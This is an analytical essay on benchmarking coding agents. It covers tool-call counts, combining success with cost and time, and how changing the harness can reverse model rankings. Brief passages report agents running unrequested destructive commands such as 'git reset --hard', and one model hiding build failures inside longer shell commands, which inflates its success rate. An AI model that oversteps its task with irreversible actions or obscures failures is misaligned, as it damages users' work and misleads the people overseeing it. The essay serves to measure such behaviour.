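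Published benchmarks provide little evidence about the work of approving tool calls. Luo and colleagues ran their agents with approvals bypassed, as did Hugging Face in *Is it agentic enough?* (2026), a benchmark of how easily agents can use a software library. An evaluator could still estimate the number of approvals by applying a team's permission rules to the logged calls, but the estimate would not show how the agent reacts when someone refuses a call.

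The total number of tool calls is also a poor measure of the load on outside services. In the DeepSeek comparison, only 4 of Pro's 1,302 calls and 10 of Flash's 1,548 used the web-fetching tool, while over a third of each model's calls read files. A shell command can send hundreds of web requests but count as one call. To protect an outside service, an evaluator should limit the requests that reach it, for example by routing them through a proxy that counts them.

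### Should agents score higher for making fewer calls?

The argument for rewarding fewer tool calls is that many calls are wasted. *CARE-PO* (2026) trains agents to make fewer calls on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Its judge labelled 61% of the original model's calls as removable, and cutting repeated calls accounted for the largest share of the reduction after training. The Korean benchmark scores efficiency directly, and at its strictest setting a single redundant call reduces that score to zero.

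Hugging Face also argues for measuring effort, but uses different metrics. It describes two agents that correctly classify the sentiment of a film review. One writes a 40-line Python script, fixes an error and reruns the script twice, while the other runs a single command. A benchmark that checks only the answer would score them equally, so Hugging Face also reports tokens, time and runs with errors.

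The first agent made more tool calls than the second only because it had to fix an error. In Hugging Face's example, it sends the whole script to Python in one shell command, so if the script had worked the first time, each agent would have made one call. Hugging Face tells the two approaches apart with "markers", which record whether an agent used a particular command or programming interface.

The strongest objection to rewarding fewer calls is that test runs are the easiest calls to cut. In the Django run, skipping the tests would cut the count from five to four, and the patch would still pass the verifier. If the first edit had been wrong, as it could be on another task, skipping them would leave the bug in place. The calendar program from ProgramBench is a real example of checking too little, since the attempt that examined the original program more often also passed more tests.

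A low count can also mean the agent gave up. When Hugging Face gave Qwen3-14B instructions for a new command-line program, the model often treated the program as a tool it could call directly, or decided it had no way to run a model. Its success rate fell from 67% without the instructions to 43% with them. Counting calls only in successful runs would remove this problem, but would still reward an agent that skips tests and happens to be right.

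Bundling is harder to judge because it can bring real benefits. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per response, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. *E-Bench* (2026) links making few calls per turn to higher token use. These benefits already appear in time and cost, so a separate reward for fewer calls would count them twice. It would also encourage agents to put unrelated operations into one command, which makes the log harder to read.

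It would be better to ask whether each call was worth making. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) proposes "marginal tool utility", which measures whether a call helps the agent pass the task. This avoids penalising an agent for useful work, but it may undervalue checks. A test run that confirms a correct patch doesn't change whether the agent passes, but it gives the developer a reason to trust the patch. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) recommends judging efficiency over the whole trajectory, because planning and checking can prevent later failures and retries.

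### Failed, repeated and irreversible actions

Narrower counts, such as the number of failed calls, are easier to defend because they measure things that users would want less of. In Podivilov and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5's edits succeeded 66% of the time in Explyt's harness and 93% of the time in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.7's edits did better in Explyt's harness, succeeding 100% of the time, compared with 92% in Claude Code. An evaluator could use these rates, but not the total number of calls, to find an edit tool that works badly with a particular model.

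Reviewers of the DeepSeek comparison found that Flash sometimes ran builds inside longer shell commands, which hid build failures. Its 99% success rate for shell commands may therefore be too high. A benchmark that penalises failed calls should check each command's output as well as its exit status.

Calls based on a false assumption about the environment are also worth counting. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 coding trajectories and found at least one such call in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Affected runs averaged 5.3 of these calls if they failed and 3.1 if they succeeded. About one in seven affected runs succeeded, not far below the roughly one in five for all runs, so the count is more useful for diagnosing problems than for predicting whether a particular run will succeed.

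The share of runs with repeated calls can be worth reporting, but it depends on the harness as well as the model. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call in 30–45% of question-answering tasks when it planned one step at a time, but in only 2–6% when it planned the whole task in advance. Podivilov and colleagues tell their judges to treat a loop of identical calls as one problem and mark it as repeated, so that it doesn't dominate the score.

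Benchmarks should count irreversible actions separately, because one can matter more than hundreds of file reads. Reviews of 32 Gemini 3.1 Pro sessions, which included 1,299 tool calls, mention several risky commands that nobody had requested, including `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes to tracked files. A benchmark could list such actions in advance and search the trajectories for them, including inside bundled shell commands.

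The same benchmark can also check whether an agent changed any files outside an allowed set. This check catches unwanted edits however the agent made them, but only if they are still there at the end of the run. It can't detect sent messages or changes to an outside service, so evidence of those has to come from the trajectory or the service's own records.

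## Combining success, time and cost in one comparison

Suppose three agents attempt the same set of tasks, with these invented results:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Time per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $4.00 | 30 minutes | $5.71 |
| B | 60% | $1.00 | 10 minutes | $1.67 |
| C | 50% | $0.40 | 12 minutes | $0.80 |

Agent A solves the most tasks, B is the fastest and C is the cheapest. People use five rules to compare them, and not all of the rules lead to the same choice. The table omits tool calls because most of their effect already appears in cost and time.

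### Ranking by success

The simplest rule ranks agents by success and lists the other measures beside it, which puts A first. The rule assumes that no saving of time or money can make up for solving fewer tasks.

That assumption is sensible for someone who wants to know what a model can do at its best, for example whether it could carry out a cyberattack. A high cost would be little reassurance, since prices can fall quickly. Such an evaluator should also set generous budgets, because a tight limit could stop the model from completing a task it is capable of.

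Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark built much like this, with 34 very long programming tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another language. Each model makes five attempts at each task, working at its maximum reasoning effort for up to 20 hours. The headline score is the mean of the five attempts, and the leaderboard also gives the best and worst attempts, the average cost and the average wall-clock time. The best attempt is closer than the mean to what the model can do with retries, and the worst shows how badly a single attempt can go. But because every model runs at maximum effort, the leaderboard can't show whether a cheaper setting would have done nearly as well.

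Developers can game a success ranking by spending more, for instance by having the agent make several attempts and submit the best one. The cost column shows the extra spending, but the developer keeps the higher rank. Price changes don't affect the order, which is an advantage over the other rules.

### Showing the Pareto frontier

A, B and C are all on the Pareto frontier because each is the best on one measure. If the chart showed only success and time, C would not be on the frontier, since B solves more tasks in less time. Adding a measure usually leaves more agents on the frontier, so a chart with many measures may exclude almost none of them.

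The frontier assumes only that higher success, less time and lower cost are better. It can therefore rule out agents that nobody should choose without setting a price for a minute or a value for a solved task, but the reader still has to pick from the rest.

The frontier is also easy to get onto. An agent that gives up immediately on every task costs almost nothing, so no other agent can beat it on cost. A company can also gain places by entering one model at many settings. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI held most of the frontier of score against cost on version 4.3 of its general Intelligence Index, where GPT-6 Astra appeared at five reasoning efforts. The number of places a company holds on a frontier is therefore a poor measure of how good its models are.

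A price change can also move an agent on or off the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) compares two Google models on the Intelligence Index. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 and took about 21 minutes per task, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and took about 36. At standard prices, Neon cost $6.44 per task and Carbon $7.76, so Neon was better on all three measures and Carbon was off the frontier. But Google was selling Carbon at half its standard price until 30 November, which would have cut its cost to about $3.88 per task. At that price, Neon would no longer have kept Carbon off the frontier.

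### Plotting success against budget

Some readers have a fixed limit, such as $2 per bug. They need to know how many tasks an agent solves within that limit, and averages can't tell them. Here is one way the costs of individual attempts could be spread that fits the averages for A, B and C:

| Budget per task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 5% | 25% | 40% |
| $1 | 20% | 45% | 48% |
| $2 | 40% | 57% | 50% |
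| $5 | 63% | 60% | 50% |
| $10 | 70% | 60% | 50% |

C is the best choice with a budget of $1 or less, B with $2 and A with $5 or more. The table assumes that an agent works the same way whatever its budget. An agent told it had only $1 might skip some exploration and solve more tasks within the limit than estimated from its unlimited runs.

In *SWE-Effi*, Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025) turned curves like these into scores. They ran five harnesses with three models on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, plotted the share of issues solved against the resources used per issue, and measured the area under each curve. An agent scores well if it solves many issues using few resources. They calculated separate scores for four budgets: 2 million tokens, $1, 30 minutes of local computing and 30 minutes of model time. To remove differences between providers, they estimated model time with a formula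 based on 515,041 logged requests. The formula allows about 1.5 seconds per request, 5 milliseconds per output token and a very small amount per input token.

The ranking of the harnesses depended on the budget. With the model Qwen3-32B, Agentless solved 48% of the issues and AutoCodeRover solved 38%, a difference of only five issues. Agentless also led under the $1 budget, by 47.1% to 37.0%. Under the budget for local computing time, AutoCodeRover led by 37.9% to 30.3%, because Agentless runs many tests. The researchers had turned off parallel processing, so Agentless might look faster in ordinary use.

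AutoCodeRover also beat Agentless on the published model-time score, by 33.1% to 29.9%, but this result conflicts with the paper's averages. Agentless took an average of 151 seconds of model time on the issues it solved, against a limit of 1,800. Its score should therefore be at least 48% × (1 − 151/1,800), or about 44%, which would put it first.

The area also depends heavily on the maximum budget, so the choice of maximum can affect which one comes first. Suppose each success in the invented table cost exactly the amount at the start of its row. Averaged over all budgets up to $10, B would score 53%, C 47% and A 46%. A would come last even though it solves the most tasks with $10. Price changes can also alter the ranking if the curve is based on dollars, but not if it is based on tokens.

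Another weakness is that the area ignores the cost of failed attempts. An agent that fails after spending five cents scores the same as one that fails after spending the full dollar. This removes the incentive to give up early, but it hides a cost that *SWE-Effi* itself found to be large. With GPT-4o-mini, the SWE-agent harness averaged 8.9 million tokens on issues it failed to solve and 1.9 million on those it solved.

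A benchmark can also combine several resources into one budget that the agent must manage. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fixed pool of credits for programming contests and deducted credits for generating tokens, running local tests and taking time. This tests whether an agent can plan its use of credits, which the leading models struggled to do. But the result depends on how the benchmark weighs tokens, tests and time against each other, and a user may weigh them differently.

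### Dividing cost by solved tasks

C has the lowest cost per solved task, at $0.80. Choosing by this measure suits someone with a fixed budget and an endless supply of similar tasks. For $100, C would solve 125 tasks, B 60 and A about 17.

Most teams have particular bugs to fix, and for them the rule puts too little weight on success because it counts only the agent's bill as the cost of an unsolved task. A company losing $1,000 a day to a fault shouldn't choose C over A to save $3.60.

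Cost per solved task also favours agents that give up on all but the easiest tasks. If agent D solved 5% of tasks at an average cost of $0.02 per task, its cost per solved task would be $0.40, half of C's. A minimum pass rate would exclude D, but someone would have to choose the minimum.

A discount for one model can change the ranking. If A's price fell by 80%, as o3's did after its release, A would cost $1.14 per solved task and move ahead of B.

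### Subtracting cost from value

The remaining rule asks how much a solved task is worth:

*Net value per task = (share solved × value of a solved task) − cost − (minutes × cost of a minute's waiting)*

If we first count only money, replacing C with B costs another $0.60 per task and solves ten more tasks per hundred, so each additional solved task costs $6. Replacing B with A costs another $3 per task for the same gain, or $30 for each additional solved task. C is the best choice if a solved task is worth less than $6, B if it's between $6 and $30, and A above that.

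| Value of a solved task | Net value of A | Net value of B | Net value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | −$0.50 | $2.00 | $2.10 |
| $20 | $10.00 | $11.00 | $9.60 |
| $50 | $31.00 | $29.00 | $24.60 |

If each minute of waiting costs $0.50, the full cost per task becomes $19 for A, $6 for B and $6.40 for C. B now solves more tasks than C at a lower cost, so it is the better choice of the two whatever a solved task is worth. A costs $13 more than B, so it is the better choice only if a solved task is worth more than $130. If a solved task is worth less than $10, none of the three is worth running.

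*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar price for waiting, the mean US wage of $33.54 an hour, or about $0.56 a minute. It adds the cost of waiting for the model's output to the token bill. In an example with GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench 2.1, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost at every setting.

They compared running the model at extra-high effort with trying low effort first and retrying only after a failed check. The second method was 4.8% cheaper in tokens and 19.5% cheaper once waiting was included. The formula leaves out time spent running tests, so the actual wait may be longer. But many developers do other work while an agent runs, and they may not have to wait at all for an overnight job. In the invented example, B always beats C only if waiting costs more than $0.30 a minute.

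Wrong patches also have a cost, because someone has to find out they're wrong. If each failure takes $10 of a developer's time, all the break-even values fall by $10. If we count only money and this checking, A beats B once a solved task is worth more than $20, and B beats C at any value. The rule as written therefore puts too little weight on success when failures are expensive to detect.

A reader can also use more than one agent. Suppose A can solve every task C can, and its attempts on the tasks C fails still cost $4 each. Trying C first, and A only when C fails, would solve 70% of tasks at an average cost of $2.40 per task attempted. This combination would beat B if a solved task is worth more than $14, while A alone would beat B only above $30. A's real costs would probably be higher, because C would leave it the harder tasks. The method also needs a reliable way to detect failures.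 On Terminal-Bench, where the verifier provided one, Sun and colleagues found that starting at the lowest effort and retrying failures at the highest solved more tasks than always using the highest, for all eight models they tested, but reduced the inference cost for only four.

Giving up early doesn't help much under this rule, because D beats C only if a solved task is worth less than about 84 cents. It is easier to manipulate the result by choosing convenient values for success and waiting. A company selling A could assume that every solved task is worth $200, and one selling C could assume $5 per solved task and $0 for waiting. Price changes also alter the result, but anyone with the token records can recalculate it.

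### The Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis ranks complete coding agents by success and reports the other measures separately. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* sets out version 2.1 of the index, from November 2026. It is the plain average of scores on three benchmarks, with three attempts per task:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 changes to real open-source software. An attempt scores zero if it fails an essential check and 70–100% otherwise.
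- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 command-line tasks, scored as pass or fail.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about how existing code works. An answer must meet every criterion to pass.

Even this success index depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. All three count equally, so one Terminal-Bench task affects the index twice as much as one FrontierCode task. The index is also not quite a pass rate, because acceptable patches can receive different scores on FrontierCode.

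Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* doesn't count cost, tokens or time in its ranking. It charts each of them separately and plots them against its index, and it warns that the highest-scoring agent may not be the best for every workflow. It calculates costs from the per-token prices that developers pay, but many people use these agents through subscriptions. A subscriber who stays within the plan's limits may pay nothing extra for a task that costs twice as much at per-token prices.

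Time affects the score only when an attempt exceeds the task's time limit and therefore scores zero. The limit stops endless runs, but it also lets server speed affect a score meant to measure success alone.

Version 2.1 also changed how the company calculates cost. It takes token counts from the test runs but applies the model's typical cache hit rate from live measurements, rather than the share of input cached during those runs. For example, if new input costs $3 per million tokens and cached input costs $0.30, a million input tokens cost about $0.44 with 95% cached and $0.84 with 80% cached. The change prevents an unusually high or low cache hit rate in one test run from distorting the cost.

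The disadvantage is that the typical rate is specific to the model, while caching also depends on the harness. When a faulty release of Claude Code cut imec's cache reuse from 97% to 30%, users paid more, but a typical rate for the model could hide the increase. If Artificial Analysis can't reconstruct an agent's token counts, or if the model's price depends on prompt length, it publishes the cost recorded during the run instead. The same column can therefore contain costs from two methods.

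### Equal scores at half the cost

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that, as a coding agent, Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same as two Claude models and cost roughly half as much. Neon ran in Google's Antigravity CLI and the Claude models in Claude Code. *GitHub's Copilot Fusion Tops Coding-Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Copilot Fusion moved ahead of all three in December.

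| Agent | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot CLI with Copilot Fusion Max | 60 | $4.13 |
| Antigravity CLI with Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

These four agents have similar scores but different costs. For someone who pays by the token, Neon is clearly a better buy than either Claude agent, unless its one-point lead is due to chance and the Claude agents are really better. Copilot Fusion has the highest score and the lowest cost. On these figures it is the best choice whatever a solved task is worth, so no combined score is needed to choose among the four. If Fusion were much slower, though, someone who also counts waiting time might choose another agent.

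A comparison of success and cost can change a lot in a few weeks. One example is Fusion, which chooses between models for each task, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026), in October Fusion was two points behind Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and cost $5.59 per task, compared with $11.42 for Claude Code. By December it was two points ahead and cost about a third as much.

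Between those results, Artificial Analysis updated the index from version 2.0 to 2.1, which uses a new edition of FrontierCode, updated verifiers for Terminal-Bench and the new cost calculation. GitHub may also have changed Fusion. The two results therefore can't show how much Fusion itself improved.

The average also hid differences between kinds of work. In October, Fusion led on Terminal-Bench with 71 but trailed Claude Code with Opus on FrontierCode, 51 to 56. Someone who mainly wanted patches for existing software would have had more reason to choose Claude Code than the two-point overall gap suggests.

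### What CursorBench adds

CursorBench comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Its tasks are ambiguous requests from real Cursor sessions, often involving several files. The leaderboard ranks models by a correctness score and lists cost, tokens and steps per task. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, keeps a separate entry for each reasoning effort because every level offers a different balance of score, cost and speed. These are some of the highest entries that Cursor lists for version 3.1:

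| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 72.9% | $18.02 | 76 |
| Claude Fable 5, extra high | 72.0% | $13.74 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5, medium | 69.8% | $8.27 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 | 46 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 | 37 |

All five are on the frontier of score and cost among the entries shown. If we treat the score as a success rate and ignore waiting, the best entry is the one with the highest expected value minus cost, which depends on how much a solved task is worth. Composer 2.5 is best below about $117, Fable 5 at medium effort from $117 to $249, at extra high effort from $249 to $476, and at max effort above $476. GPT-5.5 is never best by this measure, because it costs $3.82 more than Composer and scores only 1.1 points higher.

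The higher break-even values are much less certain than the costs. Max effort scored only 0.9 points more than extra high. If that gap were due to chance, paying another $4.28 would not be justified, however much a solved task was worth. The figures also come from Cursor, whose own model, Composer, is in the comparison.

Cursor's token column probably leaves out most of the input. It lists 63,842 tokens per task for Fable 5 at max effort, which would work out at about $282 per million tokens if those were all the tokens billed. Recalculating costs from this count after a price change would give far too low a figure.

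CursorBench has also produced close scores at very different costs. In August 2026, Elon Musk promoted Grok 4.6's first place on version 3.2, where it scored 70.8% to Claude Fable 5's 70.5%. The news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench*, noted that Fable cost $17.32 per task, about six times Grok's $2.81.

### One score or separate columns?

The case for separate columns is that users value time and money differently. A developer waiting at a screen might reasonably pay $0.50 to save a minute, while a team running agents overnight might pay nothing. A single score requires setting one price for time, which will rank agents in the wrong order for some readers. It can also hide why an agent moved up the list, since a discount, a faster server or a better model could each raise the score.

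But separate columns leave readers to weigh the measures against each other, which is the hardest part. Faisal reports that the December ranking had 17 agents, each with a score, a cost, a token count and a time. Many readers will take the agent at the top, which in practice means ranking by success alone. Whoever designs a combined score at least has to state how much a minute or a solved task is worth.

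Value minus cost is the best rule for that purpose because its assumptions are in units that readers can check against their own work. A leaderboard could let readers enter a value for a solved task and a price for waiting, then show the values at which the best agent changes. For the three invented agents, "B is best from $6 to $30 per solved task if waiting is free" is more useful than a score of 11. A reader who values each fixed bug at $100 would see that A is best, unless someone has to wait for it.

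## When a different harness reverses the order of models

A change of harness can raise the scores of two models and leave their order intact, or it can reverse the order.

Suppose models A and B both score ten points more in harness Y than in harness X:

| Equal gains | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 45% | 55% |

Model A scores five points higher than model B when both run in the same harness, whichever harness that is. But a leaderboard that ran A in X and B in Y would wrongly rank B first.

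Now suppose Y suits B better than A:

| Unequal gains | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 54% |
| Model B | 45% | 58% |

B gains 13 points and A gains 4. The nine-point difference is the model–harness interaction, and it reverses the order because it is larger than A's original five-point lead. If B had gained only seven points, the interaction would be three points and A would stay ahead by 54% to 52%. A richer harness that helps weaker models more, as Hu and colleagues found with Qwen models on repair tasks, may therefore narrow the gaps without reversing the order.

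Equal gains are easy to mistake for an interaction between model and harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* says that adding a search subagent called WarpGrep reverses the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, and cites this as a visible interaction. But Morph, which makes WarpGrep, reports that it added 2.1 to 2.2 points to every model tested. Gains that similar can't reverse the order of two models that both have the tool, unless they were almost tied without it. They can reverse the order if only one model has the tool, but then the two models are in different harnesses.

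### Six reversals in nine comparisons

In a controlled test in the same paper, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness kept the whole history and didn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried after some errors. The full one also checked the agent's work at each step, looked for loops and could return to an earlier state.

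| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model ranks first in each of the three harnesses. Comparing each pair of the three models across each pair of harnesses gives nine comparisons, and the order of the two models reverses in six of them.

Six reversals is the most this grid allows. Any two models can be ranked in only two orders, so at least two of the three harnesses must agree on each pair, and at most two of the three comparisons between harnesses can show a reversal for that pair. If the orders were random, the average would be 4.5 reversals, and six would occur in 17 of 36 equally likely cases. Three identical models whose scores differed only by chance would therefore produce six reversals almost half the time.

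Some of the gaps are also tiny. GLM leads Kimi by half a point in the minimal harness, and Kimi leads GPT-5.4 by half a point in the improved one. Half a point is one success in 200 attempts, and three of the six reversals depend on one of these two gaps. In the first run alone, both gaps were zero and only three reversals remained.

Those three involve leads of 2 to 5 points. Each agent's two runs differed by at most one task, much less than most reruns described earlier, so luck in a single run is less likely to explain these leads. But both runs used the same 100 tasks, and another 100 might have produced a different order.

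Zhang and colleagues' other main result is that the variance in scores, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, was 7.8 times as large between harnesses as between models. It averaged 18.48 across the three harnesses with the model held fixed, and 2.37 across the three models with the harness held fixed.

The choice of models and harnesses made a high ratio likely. The researchers picked models that scored between 44.6 and 45.4 on a public coding leaderboard, and designed the harnesses to range from bare to elaborate. They limit their claim to models of similar ability and don't present 7.8 as a universal figure. When models differ more in ability, the choice of model can matter more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks and found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range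 between harnesses.

Neither ratio measures how often the order of models reverses. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, proves that which of the two average variances is larger depends only on the general differences between harnesses and between models, because the interaction between harness and model adds the same amount to both.

In this grid, general differences between harnesses account for 16.7 of the variance, general differences between models for 0.6, and the interaction for 1.8. Without the interaction, every model would gain equally from a change of harness and the order would stay the same, yet the ratio would rise from 7.8 to about 30. The stability of the order depends instead on how large the interaction is relative to the differences between models. Here it is about three times as large, which is why the order is so unstable.

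### The reversal on CORE-Bench

The strongest case comes from HAL's tests on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing scientific papers. The team first ran every model in HAL's own harness, CORE-Agent. Researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, and they confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
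|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 drops from first to last among the four models, and Opus 4.5 rises from third to first. Four of the six pairs change order.

The percentages fit a benchmark of 45 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. In CORE-Agent it solved only four fewer tasks than Opus 4.1, so it is less certain that Opus 4.1 was really better there. Even if the two models were equal in CORE-Agent, results from that harness alone would not have shown the gap of about 36 points between them.

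The HAL team later corrected errors in the grading and raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95%. That figure isn't comparable with the others in the table, because the team reached it by checking Opus 4.5's answers by hand. The 78% and 42% come from the original grading.

The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. Neither explanation easily fits all four rows. Sonnet 4 gained 14 points in Claude Code despite belonging to an earlier generation, and Opus 4.1 did better with the detailed instructions even though it was the strongest model in CORE-Agent.

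### Forty-eight points on SWE-bench Verified Mini

HAL also has results on ordinary bug fixes. Its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard uses 50 tasks, usually with one run per agent. The leaderboard names the harness for only a few entries, but Zhang and colleagues identify the two harnesses behind these scores as SWE-agent and HAL's own general-purpose harness:

| Model | SWE-agent | HAL's general harness |
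|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% |

o4-mini and GPT-5 swap places, but o4-mini's lead is four tasks and GPT-5's is three, so this could easily be chance.

Another pair of models, both run at high effort, gives somewhat better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% in SWE-agent and 40% in the general harness. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 46%, but neither score is labelled with a harness. The order reverses whichever Opus score belongs to which harness, because Sonnet scored above both in SWE-agent and below both in the general harness. Even so, Sonnet may trail in the general harness by only three tasks.

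The sizes of the drops are more informative than the reversals. Every OpenAI model on the leaderboard has one score of 12% or lower, while no Claude model scores below 24%. One entry for o3 cost $586 and solved no tasks. These models solve about half the tasks elsewhere, so their near-zero scores suggest that the general harness has a problem specific to OpenAI's models, perhaps in how it reads their responses. Such a fault can reverse the order of two models, but fixing it would probably restore the order.

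### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

In a much-quoted example, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, but the two numbers come from different sources.

The lower score comes from Scale Labs, the company that runs the benchmark. Its *SWE-Bench Pro* lists Opus 4.5 at 45.89%, plus or minus 3.60 points, on 731 public tasks. The agent could take up to 250 turns and had no cost limit. Zhang and colleagues took the higher score, 55.4%, from Morph's leaderboard. Quesma (2026) lists the same number and marks it as self-reported.

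*Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports a smaller gap from running several agents on the same 731 tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 49.75% in Claude Code, 50.21% in Cursor and 51.80% in Auggie. On these figures, moving from the standard harness to Claude Code adds about four points instead of 9.5. Joobandi works at Augment Code, which sells the Auggie coding agent and has an interest in it coming first, but the company has less obvious reason to get Claude Code's score wrong by five points.

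To check for a reversal, we can compare Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 Codex. In Scale's harness, GPT-5.2 Codex scored 41.0%, about five points below Opus 4.5. Morph lists it at 56.4% in its developer's own harness, which would put it one point ahead of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. But in Joobandi's runs, GPT-5.2 Codex scored 46.47% in Codex, three points behind Opus 4.5. So whether the order reverses depends on whose measurements we use. Morph's and Joobandi's figures also come from running each model in its own developer's harness rather than a shared one.

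A cleaner possible reversal appears on SWE-bench Verified. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of Qwen3-Coder-Next in SWE-agent, 76.0 to 70.6, but behind it in mini-SWE-agent, 68.4 to 71.1. Wizwand collects these scores from other sources, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's lead in mini-SWE-agent is small, at 2.7 points.

### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

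If native harnesses regularly gave their own models a large advantage, METR's time horizons would be too low, because METR mostly uses two general harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent takes one action at a time and looks at the result. In Triframe, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the agent acts.

In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in its native harness, Claude Code, and in ReAct. It also ran GPT-5 in its native harness, Codex, and in Triframe. METR estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the results and recalculating the time horizons. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

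A result near 50% means the data don't favour either harness. It doesn't prove the two are equally good, because noisy data can give 50% too. The 14.5% result leans towards Triframe, but not strongly enough to rule out chance.

METR also checked whether its set-up had held the native harnesses back. It gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. Claude Code's results hadn't clearly levelled off by 8 million, so METR repeated that test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored them.

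One remaining problem was that Claude Code and Codex are built mainly for use with a person present, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. Another was that METR used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version tuned for coding, which might benefit more from Codex. METR's researcher thinks this is plausible but doubts that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon.

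This test shows that a native harness isn't always better, but it can't show whether the order of the models changes, because the two models never ran in the same harness. A footnote suggests that the better harness may depend on the model: in preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR therefore compared each native harness with whichever of its own harnesses suited the model better, which is a harder test for the native harnesses than a comparison with one fixed harness.

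*What Does a Harness Buy?* reaches a similar conclusion with more models. None of the three production harnesses it tested led consistently across seven models. Changing the harness usually changed about as many task outcomes as running the same agent again. The exceptions were particular pairings of harness and model, and one harness had the largest deficit on one model and the largest lead on another.

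### Two larger grids

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran three models in seven harnesses on 350 bug fixes and other issues in eight groups of programming languages. Most of the harnesses are general assistants such as OpenClaw, not specialised coding tools. Each agent attempted every task three times, for a total of 22,050 attempts. These are the results for four of the harnesses:

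| Harness | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 81.7% | 73.1% | 62.8% |
| nanobot | 79.6% | 68.7% | 52.5% |
| ZeroClaw | 76.1% | 69.7% | 58.3% |
| GenericAgent | 71.5% | 62.9% | 38.5% |

DeepSeek comes first, GLM second and Qwen third in all seven harnesses. The order never reverses in the 63 comparisons, and neighbouring models are always at least 6.4 points apart.

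The harnesses still affect the models unequally. Moving from Hermes Agent to GenericAgent lowers Qwen's score by 24.3 points and the other two models' scores by 10.2 points each. But Qwen was already last, so its extra drop of about 14 points widens the gap without changing the order of the models. The order of the harnesses is less stable. nanobot scores higher than ZeroClaw with DeepSeek but lower with GLM and Qwen.

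The three models differ much more in ability than the ones Zhang and colleagues chose, which probably explains most of the contrast between the two studies. DeepSeek's own harness came fourth of seven with DeepSeek's model, another case in which a native harness had no clear advantage.

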